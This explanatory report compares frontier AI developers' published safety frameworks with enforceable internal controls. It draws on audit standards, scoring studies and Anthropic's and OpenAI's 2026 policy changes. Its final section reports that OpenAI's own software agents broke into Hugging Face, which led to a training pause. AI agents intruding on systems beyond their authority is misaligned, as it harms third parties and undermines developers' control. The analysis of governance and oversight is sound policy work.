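# Published Safety Frameworks and Enforceable Controls at Frontier AI Developers: How to Measure the Difference

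## Published promises, legal duties and working controls

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains highly capable general-purpose AI models states which severe risks it tests for, which results will lead it to act, and which safeguards it will then apply. Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one, and the European Union expects much the same of companies that offer their models there. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine such bills, codes and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. The American laws mostly apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California and New York add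 a revenue test of $500 million a year.

Readers of a framework can see what a company has promised, but it is much harder to see whether the company keeps that promise, because testing, access decisions and arguments over launch dates happen in private. Two companies could publish the same commitment on monitoring. At one, an engineer cannot give all staff access to a new model until the monitoring is running. At the other, nobody has acted on the commitment since it was published. Regulators and others who rely on these frameworks need evidence that would distinguish the two companies.

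### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed research review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. A typical framework describes tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. The thresholds are the weak point because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers have no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable and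 often fail to link a capability to the real-world damage it could do. Readers then have to guess at a threshold from the response attached to it.

Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry writes, interprets and enforces itself. A government can take over one of these jobs and leave the others alone. An ex ante regime is law that imposes duties before any harm occurs, as a building code does, while liability law determines who pays afterward. In practice the categories overlap. Under the American state laws, a developer still writes its own safety rules, but the state requires it to have some and publish them. The EU AI Act contains a few broad duties and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, an arrangement that CSIS calls coregulatory. CSIS also observes that the stricter American bills failed, while the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already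 doing. A legislature can therefore give a company's promise legal backing without changing its content.

The term "internal control" comes from accounting and public administration. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, defines it as a process, run by an organisation's overseers, managers and staff, that gives reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives. GAO distinguishes policies, which state what management expects people to do, from procedures, which are the actions that carry out the policies. For AI developers, it is more useful to define an internal control narrowly, as a procedure inside the company that prevents or detects a specified failure and has an owner, a trigger and a record. By that standard, much of what companies put in their safety frameworks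 is policy, and any corresponding controls are outside the frameworks.

Controls provide only "reasonable" assurance. According to GAO, human error, biased judgement, collusion and management override can defeat even a well-built control. Override is the main concern at an AI developer, because the executives with the strongest reasons to launch on time may well outrank the person who objects.

### Two meanings of "enforceable"

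People call a safety commitment enforceable in two senses. In the internal sense, someone outside the team that wants to go ahead, such as a safety officer or a board committee, can stop that team. In the external sense, a regulator or a court can compel the company to keep its commitment or punish it for a breach.

A company can have a working control without a legal duty to keep it. Suppose the board has given its safety officer a veto over launches, and she has used it twice, but no statute covers it. If the chief executive persuades the board to withdraw the veto, the control is gone and no outsider has grounds to complain.

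A company can also have a legal duty to follow its framework without a working control that enforces it. For example, a law might penalise developers for breaking their own published frameworks, while nobody at the company has the authority to hold back a launch. An attorney general could sue the company and win, but the model might have been running for a year by then.

GAO does not count oversight by external auditors as part of an organisation's internal control system, and it leaves responsibility for that system with management. A new regulator therefore does not by itself add an internal control to any company. It may well give a board a reason to create one, since a safety officer with a veto costs little compared with a large penalty. But that is a hypothesis about incentives, and someone still has to look inside the company to find out whether the board has created one.

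### One commitment, four levels of evidence

Suppose a developer promises not to allow large-scale internal use of a model rated high-risk without monitoring. Internal use matters because a company's own staff and software agents may work with a model well before the public sees it. Evidence that the company keeps the promise can come at four levels: the written rule, the design of a procedure, the operation of that procedure, and its consequences.

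The written rule is the sentence in the published framework. The record of it is the dated document, its earlier versions and the minute showing that the board or an executive adopted it. Even at this level, a reviewer can check whether the company has defined the rule's vague terms. For example, the company may not have said how many users make a use "large-scale", which test result makes a model "high-risk", or whether "monitoring" means that a person reads the alerts or only that a server stores the logs. If it leaves all of this open, almost nothing it does will breach the rule.

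At the design level, the developer has a procedure that could carry out the rule. The procedure defines "large-scale" as a number, say 200 accounts. A high-risk rating puts an automatic hold on the access system, and one named person, who does not report to the product team, can lift the hold after checking that the monitoring works. The records are the internal procedure, the settings of the access system, the document that gives this person her authority, and the rota of people who read the alerts. An outsider can use them to work out whether the procedure would fulfil the promise if everyone followed it. It might not if, for example, the hold counts employee accounts but not automated agents, because one employee could then run a thousand copies of the model without triggering it.

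Operation means that there are records of the procedure running when something triggered it. The company rated the model high-risk on 3 March, the monitoring went live on 5 March, and account number 201 opened on 9 March. Separate systems logged those events at the time, and the dates are in the right order. If account 201 had opened on 4 March, the control would have failed, however good the framework was. An outsider would also want a list of every model the company used during the period, because a model the company never rated would be missing from the rating records.

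Consequence means that the control stopped or changed something, or that someone was penalized for breaching it. The record might be a refused request for access, a delayed launch, an account closed after an alert, or a regulator's penalty. Consequences are hard to fake but easy to misread. A control that has never blocked anything may not work, or it may be so well known that nobody tries to get past it. A consequence can also occur without a control, as when a chief executive pauses a model after a week of bad press.

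### How auditors test a control

Financial auditors have well-developed rules for the two middle levels. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies, maintains the standard for those audits, *AS 2201*. To test design effectiveness, an auditor asks whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control runs as designed and whether the person running it has that authority and competence.

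Design and operation can each fail without the other. A design is deficient when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would miss its target even if everyone followed it, as with the hold that ignores automated agents. Operation is deficient when people do not follow a sound design, or when the person in charge lacks the authority to carry it out. The last condition is quite relevant to AI developers. If the launch team may ignore a safety officer, the control fails this test, even if she always files her objections on time. GAO adds a step between design and operation called implementation, which means putting the control into use. A monitoring procedure fails at this step if management approved it but nobody installed the software for it.

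PCAOB also ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control afresh. For the monitoring promise, inquiry means asking the safety lead whether the monitoring is on, observation means watching the team handle an alert, and inspection means reading the access logs. Re-performance could mean requesting account number 201 with the monitoring switched off and checking whether the system refuses. Re-performance can also test a control that has never blocked anything, because the auditor makes the request that should trigger it.

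Under PCAOB rules, inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective. To an auditor, a published framework is little more than a company's written answer to an inquiry. It is not clear that companies' own checks fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations in a voluntary international reporting scheme, which found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

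Two further rules carry over to AI. First, concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works, although PCAOB does not demand perfection, and a control with an occasional lapse can still be effective. Second, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will fail to catch a serious error, not on whether such an error has occurred. A developer therefore cannot answer questions about its monitoring just by noting that nothing bad has happened.

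Many financial controls, however, run repeatedly on similar transactions, and accountants largely agree on what counts as a misstatement. A frontier developer may rate only a handful of models in a year, and experts disagree about what the ratings should be. An auditor could confirm that crossing a threshold triggered the right procedure without knowing whether the threshold was in the right place.

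### Why sincere and merely compliant companies publish the same text

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy but its daily practice stays the same. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and rules because society expects them to. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. But general rules repeatedly conflict with the demands of particular tasks, and an organisation that inspected itself closely would mostly create a public record of its own inconsistencies. Managers therefore keep the formal structure on display and leave staff to sort out the work informally. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on cure rates. As a result, organisations in the same industry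 have similar formal structures but differ a great deal in practice.

This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argued that the good faith displayed in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent". Employees believe in the policy and assume that somebody else is carrying it out, and outsiders find it more comfortable to assume the same. The text of a framework is therefore a poor way to sort companies. One developer may publish the monitoring promise because it means to monitor, while another publishes the same promise because the law requires a framework and its competitors' frameworks include one. Even the sincere developer might never have given anyone the job. A developer may also do more than its framework shows. Meyer and Rowan describe committed staff who make things work backstage in ways the formal rules do not cover, and a developer with such staff may monitor its models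 carefully but have little on paper to prove it.

Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper about schools and hospitals illustrates its argument with examples and doesn't measure how often decoupling occurs, but it does make a usable prediction. They expected work to follow an organization's rules closely where outsiders can easily judge the output, as buyers can with a car, and to depart from the rules where outsiders cannot. AI developers do both kinds of work. Customers quickly find out whether a model writes good code, but hardly anyone can tell whether a safeguard has made a catastrophe less likely. If the theory is right, a company could measure its products rigorously while its safety work is decoupled from its rules.

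Meyer and Rowan also predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection and that outsiders would accept this. Legislators included compulsory third-party evaluation in drafts of both the California and New York laws but later removed it, while Illinois kept the requirement. CSIS links the removals to industry opposition, a more direct explanation than Meyer and Rowan's.

### Instruments in force or on the way

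The table below lists the main instruments as of October 2026, in order of date. It gives January 2026 as the start of California's SB 53, because the governor signed the bill in September 2025 and California statutes ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January. CSIS gives the start as January 2027.

| Date | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Twenty AI companies pledge, voluntarily, to publish and follow safety frameworks |
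| January 2026 | California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state |
| August 2026 | EU AI Act, enforcement powers | The European Commission can enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework and report incidents, ordinarily within 72 hours |
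| 2027 and 2028 | Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties phase in, with compulsory third-party evaluation |

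## Scoring companies from their public documents

Outsiders who rate AI developers rely mostly on what the developers publish, since they can see little else. Of the four levels of evidence, their ratings cover the written rule well and sometimes cover the design of procedures. They contain very little about whether a procedure ran or changed a decision. The ratings can still be useful, because a careful reader of these documents can sometimes spot a control that would fail even if everyone followed it.

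### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they did.

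In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine from companies' own publications whether they had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording, and scored each of the sixteen companies 1 or 0 on each indicator. A company scored 1 if it had published enough to show that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the search found no such document, whatever the reason. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. The search ended on 31 December 2024, so the scores reflect what companies had disclosed by then and are a poor guide to their conduct now.

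The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while non-members averaged 41%.

The last two comparisons are nearly the same because all six members of the Forum were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early didn't matter much in itself. A more likely explanation for the difference is that large companies building the most capable models publish more, and that the White House had such companies in mind when it drafted the commitments.

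The companies did worst on the security of model weights. The three indicators for this commitment were keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, and most companies met none. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The difference between the two matches the effect of changing one company's score, and they give Palantir zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

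The low scores for securing model weights do not mean that the weights were badly protected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons to keep their defences quiet. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Companies scored best on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models. Both the top and the bottom of the ranking therefore depend partly on how the scorers handled commitments that did not apply.

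The scorers also had to make many judgement calls. Two of them separately rated all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people answering at random, with about as many 1s as the final scores contain, would agree roughly half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to protect children. Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

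One of their indicators came closer to testing a control. A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process. OpenAI failed, although it had the highest overall score.

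### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scores the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after the 2024 Seoul summit. It uses only the frameworks and leaves out model cards (the technical reports that accompany a new model) and research papers, which may describe something a company did only once. Each framework is scored on 65 weighted criteria, most of which adapt established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

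The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each criterion gets a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that says it will take it.

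Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
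| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They took the highest score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combined those scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted all of its peers' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could adopt risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banking or nuclear power. It is narrowest for risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suggest the necessary methods may not exist yet.

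The 54% is good evidence against a company that says stronger commitments are impractical, because another company has already written them down. But it is a maximum for published documents, and a developer could reach it by copying its competitors' best paragraphs into its own framework without hiring any auditors. Ambitious promises may also be easier for some companies to make than for others. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are unlikely to cross a dangerous threshold gives up little by promising to stop there.

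### How a sentence earns 90%

The criterion on external audit shows how the scoring works. It concerns whether a company commits to having outsiders review its risk management.

G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% because it promised annual external audits of its compliance with the framework and outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% because it committed to third-party reviews about once a year, but these cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether those procedures reduced the risk. OpenAI scored 50% for requiring outside validation of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but not an audit of its compliance with the whole framework. Cohere scored 25% for independent attempts to break into its systems. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% for mentioning that outside experts might be involved.

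This is a sensible ranking of the texts. An annual audit of compliance is a stronger promise than a remark about outside expertise, and a reader can see from the wording what separates Anthropic's promise from G42's. But G42 could earn its 90% before any auditor had visited. It could also hire a weak auditor and keep the score, since Stelling and colleagues say openly that they check whether a commitment is present and cannot judge its quality. The wording of their scale is a little misleading here, because it describes a 90% score as one where implementation appears complete, and a framework cannot show that. (SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.)

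To assess more than the written rule, a scorer would need the auditor's contract, the list of records the auditor saw, the audit report, and evidence of what G42 changed afterwards.

Some of SaferAI's other criteria do assess how a control is designed. OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and recommends what to do about them. It scored only 50% on whether anyone can challenge management, because the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to make decisions without the group. OpenAI also scored 90% for board oversight, since a board committee can demand information and the board can reverse a decision. The document alone shows that the advisory group has no veto and that any power to stop a launch against the leadership's wishes sits with the board, but it doesn't show whether the board has ever used that power.

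All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Any company could fix this with one sentence, which would be useful because an evaluator could cite it if the company tried to edit a report.

Repeated scoring can also show when a framework has become vaguer. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while its third referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues marked it down for this. DeepMind may have kept all three councils, but outsiders no longer know which body to ask about.

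### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. The indicators range from dangerous-capability tests and whistleblowing policies to watermarking and military use. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

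Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its average of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 required for a C+. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its members agreed.

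The index has better evidence of what companies do than the other two studies. For risk assessment, the panel is supposed to grade the tests companies carried out and ignore their stated commitments. Incidents also affect the grades. For example, the reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reading only Meta's framework would not have revealed this.

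For five companies, the panel also had answers to the institute's survey about matters such as internal use of models and outside testing. These answers fill some gaps, but they are still the companies' own accounts, which are "inquiry" in the PCAOB's terms. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its safety grade a little by responding.

The panel's complaints about frameworks were close to SaferAI's. The leading companies had published fuller documents as legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also noted that nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Axios'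 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave more attention to another finding, that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause.

### Comparing the scores

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | SaferAI (framework text) | AI Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
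| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The absolute scores don't mean much. OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% differ because the two studies applied different standards, not because the company got worse. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published any adequate evidence that it kept a fairly loose promise, while Stelling and colleagues measured its framework against what they call an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice.

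The three methods produce broadly similar rankings, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places in each column. This may be because they have the strongest controls. But they also publish a great deal, which raises a company's score to some degree under all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence of strong controls than it looks.

The rankings usually differ because the scorers considered different evidence. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because its framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. It scores well below Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index, where the panel also considers research, testing and conduct. Neither ranking is wrong, but they don't show which company's controls work.

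### Two ways to be wrong

A company can get credit in a document score for text that nobody follows. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI's method would not detect such a lapse, because it scores each framework on the assumption that the company follows it. As the scores become better known, companies have more reason to write their frameworks to score well.

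Scoring from public documents can also give a company too little credit, because it misses practices the company doesn't publish. A developer might monitor its models carefully and score zero for it because its framework doesn't mention the monitoring. Companies have legitimate reasons for leaving such things out, including security and confidential arrangements with governments. California can also now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and a detailed promise is easier to break than a vague one. Scoring studies reward detail, so companies have incentives in both directions, and it isn't obvious which will be stronger.

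These errors can rank a careful company that discloses little below a careless one that writes well. Adding more criteria does not help, because both errors come from relying on documents. Stelling and colleagues also conclude that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart without independent auditing.

Public documents can reveal certain weaknesses. If a framework says that executives may overrule the safety group, a reader can tell without seeing the company's files that the group cannot stop them. But a promise that executives will never overrule the group does not prove that the group can stop them, because the company may not keep it. A low score based on what a framework says therefore deserves more weight than a high one. A low score based on what a framework leaves out is harder to interpret.

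### What silence is worth

Defenders of document scoring usually argue that omissions are informative. The companies made their promises in public, they control what they publish, and a company with good practices to report will generally report them. Wang and colleagues add that every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal a little more without helping thieves.

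The strength of this argument depends on how often companies of each kind stay silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten developers with working monitoring publish a promise to monitor their models, and that six in ten without it do too. Seeing the promise then multiplies the odds that a developer really monitors by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, so in this example silence is much stronger evidence than the promise.

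The result changes if careful companies also have reasons to keep quiet. For weight security, suppose half of the companies with strong protection describe it in public, and four in ten of the others describe something similar. Silence now multiplies the odds that a company has strong protection by 0.5/0.6, reducing them by only about a sixth, so a zero on weight security is weak evidence of bad security. A company that scores zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws probably has no working reward scheme, and the evidence is much stronger in this case because such a scheme hardly works if outsiders don't know about it. Eight of the sixteen White House signatories scored zero on rewards.

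If a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, both kinds of company publish one and the factor falls to 1. Outsiders then can't infer anything about whether a company's controls work from the fact that it has a framework, although they may still learn something from the framework's details.

### Whether scores change what companies publish

A second defence of scoring is that it improves the evidence over time, because companies publish more to avoid bad marks. Some evidence supports this. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the AI Safety Index's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition. Five also answered for the summer 2026 edition. SaferAI encourages more specific changes by attaching a suggested improvement to every score.

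The longest series of scores, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is less encouraging. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to rate how much AI companies disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes the researchers made in 2025, when they made the test harder and added companies. Even so, three years of public scoring had not produced a lasting rise. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so some companies seem to care far more about these scores than others.

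More disclosure would also help only if companies released records that let scorers check a control, such as logs showing when a threshold was crossed and who approved the next step. A longer framework just gives scorers more text to grade. None of the three studies requires companies to release records like these logs for a good score.

### Who checks compliance

Hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether they follow their frameworks. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments how they had kept them. Six replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers, but nobody inspected the work behind them. Wang and colleagues proposed that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done for each commitment. This would make gaps easier to see, though the companies would still be writing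 the reports.

The OECD analysis in the *International AI Safety Report* gives little reason to think that companies' own checks fill the gap. Internal auditors could do some of this work, but seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. Only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside reviews of compliance.

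## How companies changed or kept their own rules in 2026

How a company acts when a safety rule becomes hard to keep is better evidence of its controls than the rule's text. Two sets of events in 2026 provided conflicting evidence of this kind. In February, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to stop training when its safeguards were inadequate. Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped planned work without an order from a court or regulator.

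### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to protect it with a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the underlying commitment as one to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

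Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, detailed what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protection that was not ready. ASL-3 was aimed mainly at preventing weapons misuse and theft by non-state attackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that were equally protective. If none were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also stop training any new model at least as capable as the unprotected one until ASL-3 security was in place.

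On paper this was a well-designed control, with a trigger, an owner and a condition for restarting. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The detailed pause clause also covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. For more dangerous models, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards before training or deployment, and this was the promise likely to become harder to keep as models improved.

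Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models. It defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

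| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | A model needs ASL-3 security that is not in place, and a model in training is at least as capable | Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk |
| When it may resume | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | It has a strong safety argument or has lost its lead, or it has matched its careful competitors |
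| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with board and trust approval in one case |

If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models and one competitor protects its model badly, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. This may well be the most likely situation. The policy also requires clear or strong evidence before a duty applies, but it states that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell. If the company doesn't know what its competitors are doing, it will usually have no duty to delay.

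The rewrite also added information that outsiders could use. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and any noteworthy departures from what the previous report described. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer only had to inform them. A study that scored only the pause commitment would find that Anthropic weakened its rule about stopping, but would miss this new veto and the promise of more records on how its safeguards operate.

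### Who can change the policy

In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Neither the trust nor any outsider can veto a change. In version 2.2, the company promised to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 allows publication on the same day, and was itself published the day it took effect. The board can therefore hold the chief executive to the policy or release him from it, and the public may not learn of the release until it takes effect.

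Anthropic has often used this procedure. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of updates that, under the first version, it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company extended the interval to six months in the next version because it thought deadlines were producing rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude employees with sophisticated access to model weights, saying that the threats in question did not justify defending against such employees. Both explanations are reasonable, and outsiders know about the missed deadline only because Anthropic disclosed it. But in both cases the company relaxed a requirement around the time it had to meet it.

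Four more versions followed version 3.0 in under five months. One strengthened an internal control by letting the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the revision, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little cause to expect acceleration. The threshold determines when the duties to delay can apply and when outside review becomes compulsory.

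Version 3.4 also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its rules do not cover. The company had added a statement to this effect in April to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. The wording in version 3.4 is useful as a statement of intent, but a breach would be very hard to show.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation, and the third was that no company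 could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that stopping the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how competitors and governments respond. A pause that persuaded a government to act, or another company to follow, could reduce risk even if the company that paused lost ground.

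Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The text of version 2.2 supports him, but his point also confirms much of what critics had said about voluntary rules. If a company's board can repeal a pledge whenever it becomes burdensome, outsiders cannot rely on the pledge in the very situation they want it for.

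Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this was predictable. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund a company whose safety rules reduce its returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar explanation when he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

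Gallagher also quotes Karnofsky's remark that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure was foreseeable because the people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold also ran the company that would have to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Removing the automatic pause is one way to relieve the pressure, but having someone else make the judgement would also have relieved it while preserving the rule.

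Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Gallagher similarly wants an independent organisation to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounting. They disagree mainly about what a company owes the public before any such body exists. Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law, leaving its fuller commitments in a policy she regards as not legally binding.

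### Work that companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause came after its own software agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The main trigger was the intrusion rather than a test result. But OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its published framework, so a written rule may have played some part.

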